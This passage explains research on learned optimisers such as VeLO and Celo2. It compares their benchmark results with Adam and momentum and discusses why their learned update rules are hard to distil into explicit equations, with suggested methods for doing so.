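
Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. On nine combinations of graph network and dataset, the optimiser reached an average accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 73.8% for Adam and 73.0% for momentum. On a small GPT model, its loss was 4.250 against Adam's 4.268. As in the BERT comparison, all the baselines ran with default hyperparameters, so tuning might shrink these leads. Untuned baselines also sometimes won, as on a vision transformer, where momentum reached 32.5% accuracy and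 the learned optimiser 31.1% at the best point of each run, chosen using validation data.

On the small BERT model, limiting the optimiser's memory to the last 63 steps raised the loss to 3.824 and removed its entire advantage over Adam. On the other problems, the optimiser did almost as well with the shorter history.

Because the update is a weighted sum, at most 17 coefficients describe what the optimiser does to a group at any step. Choi and colleagues plotted them for one graph network and found that they changed noticeably between steps 24 and 55. When they switched that run to Adam at step 33, it ended with a training loss of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Adam therefore isn't an adequate substitute there, but a fixed set of coefficients might be. To test this, one could average the coefficients over several runs, freeze them and measure the loss. If the loss changed little, the rule would be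 momentum with an unusual pattern of decay.

### Why nobody has simply written VeLO down

None of the papers on these optimisers presents, in its main text, an explicit rule extracted from one. In 2022, Metz and colleagues listed reverse-engineering VeLO and distilling its mechanisms into simpler optimisers among the open questions. Janson and colleagues propose distillation in the opposite direction, training a learned optimiser to imitate SOAP, a computationally demanding hand-designed one.

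VeLO is hard to turn into readable rules for several reasons. Its per-parameter network has more than 20 inputs, and symbolic regression failed with 20 in the study by Goldie and colleagues. Its LSTM also carries 1,024 numbers per tensor from step to step, for up to 200,000 steps. Fixed-point analysis could in principle describe this state, but it requires constant inputs, and one of VeLO's inputs is the fraction of training completed. A researcher would have to hold that input constant and repeat the analysis for different stages of training.

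The connections between tensors also make it harder to fit an equation. The same features lead to different updates in another layer or at another time, so a record of one parameter's features and updates is not enough. Within a single tensor at a single step, though, the function is just a network with about 150 weights. One could fit a formula there and then examine how its constants vary across layers and over training.

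Celo2 avoids most of this. It has no learned memory, it uses the same small network for every tensor, and the interactions between parameters come from known formulas. Someone could record the network's output before orthogonalisation and fit an equation to it. The original design had 39 inputs, and Celo2 drops the 11 that encode training progress. The remaining 28 are still a lot for a search program, but many are the same gradient averaged over different periods, so a person could start with a weighted sum of the three momentum terms.

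The fit should measure errors after orthogonalisation, which would remove many of the errors in the raw output. Final loss would be a poor test on the 124-million-parameter model, where the network beats momentum by only 0.0005. A better test would be whether the equation reproduces the lower loss that Celo2 had earlier in the run.
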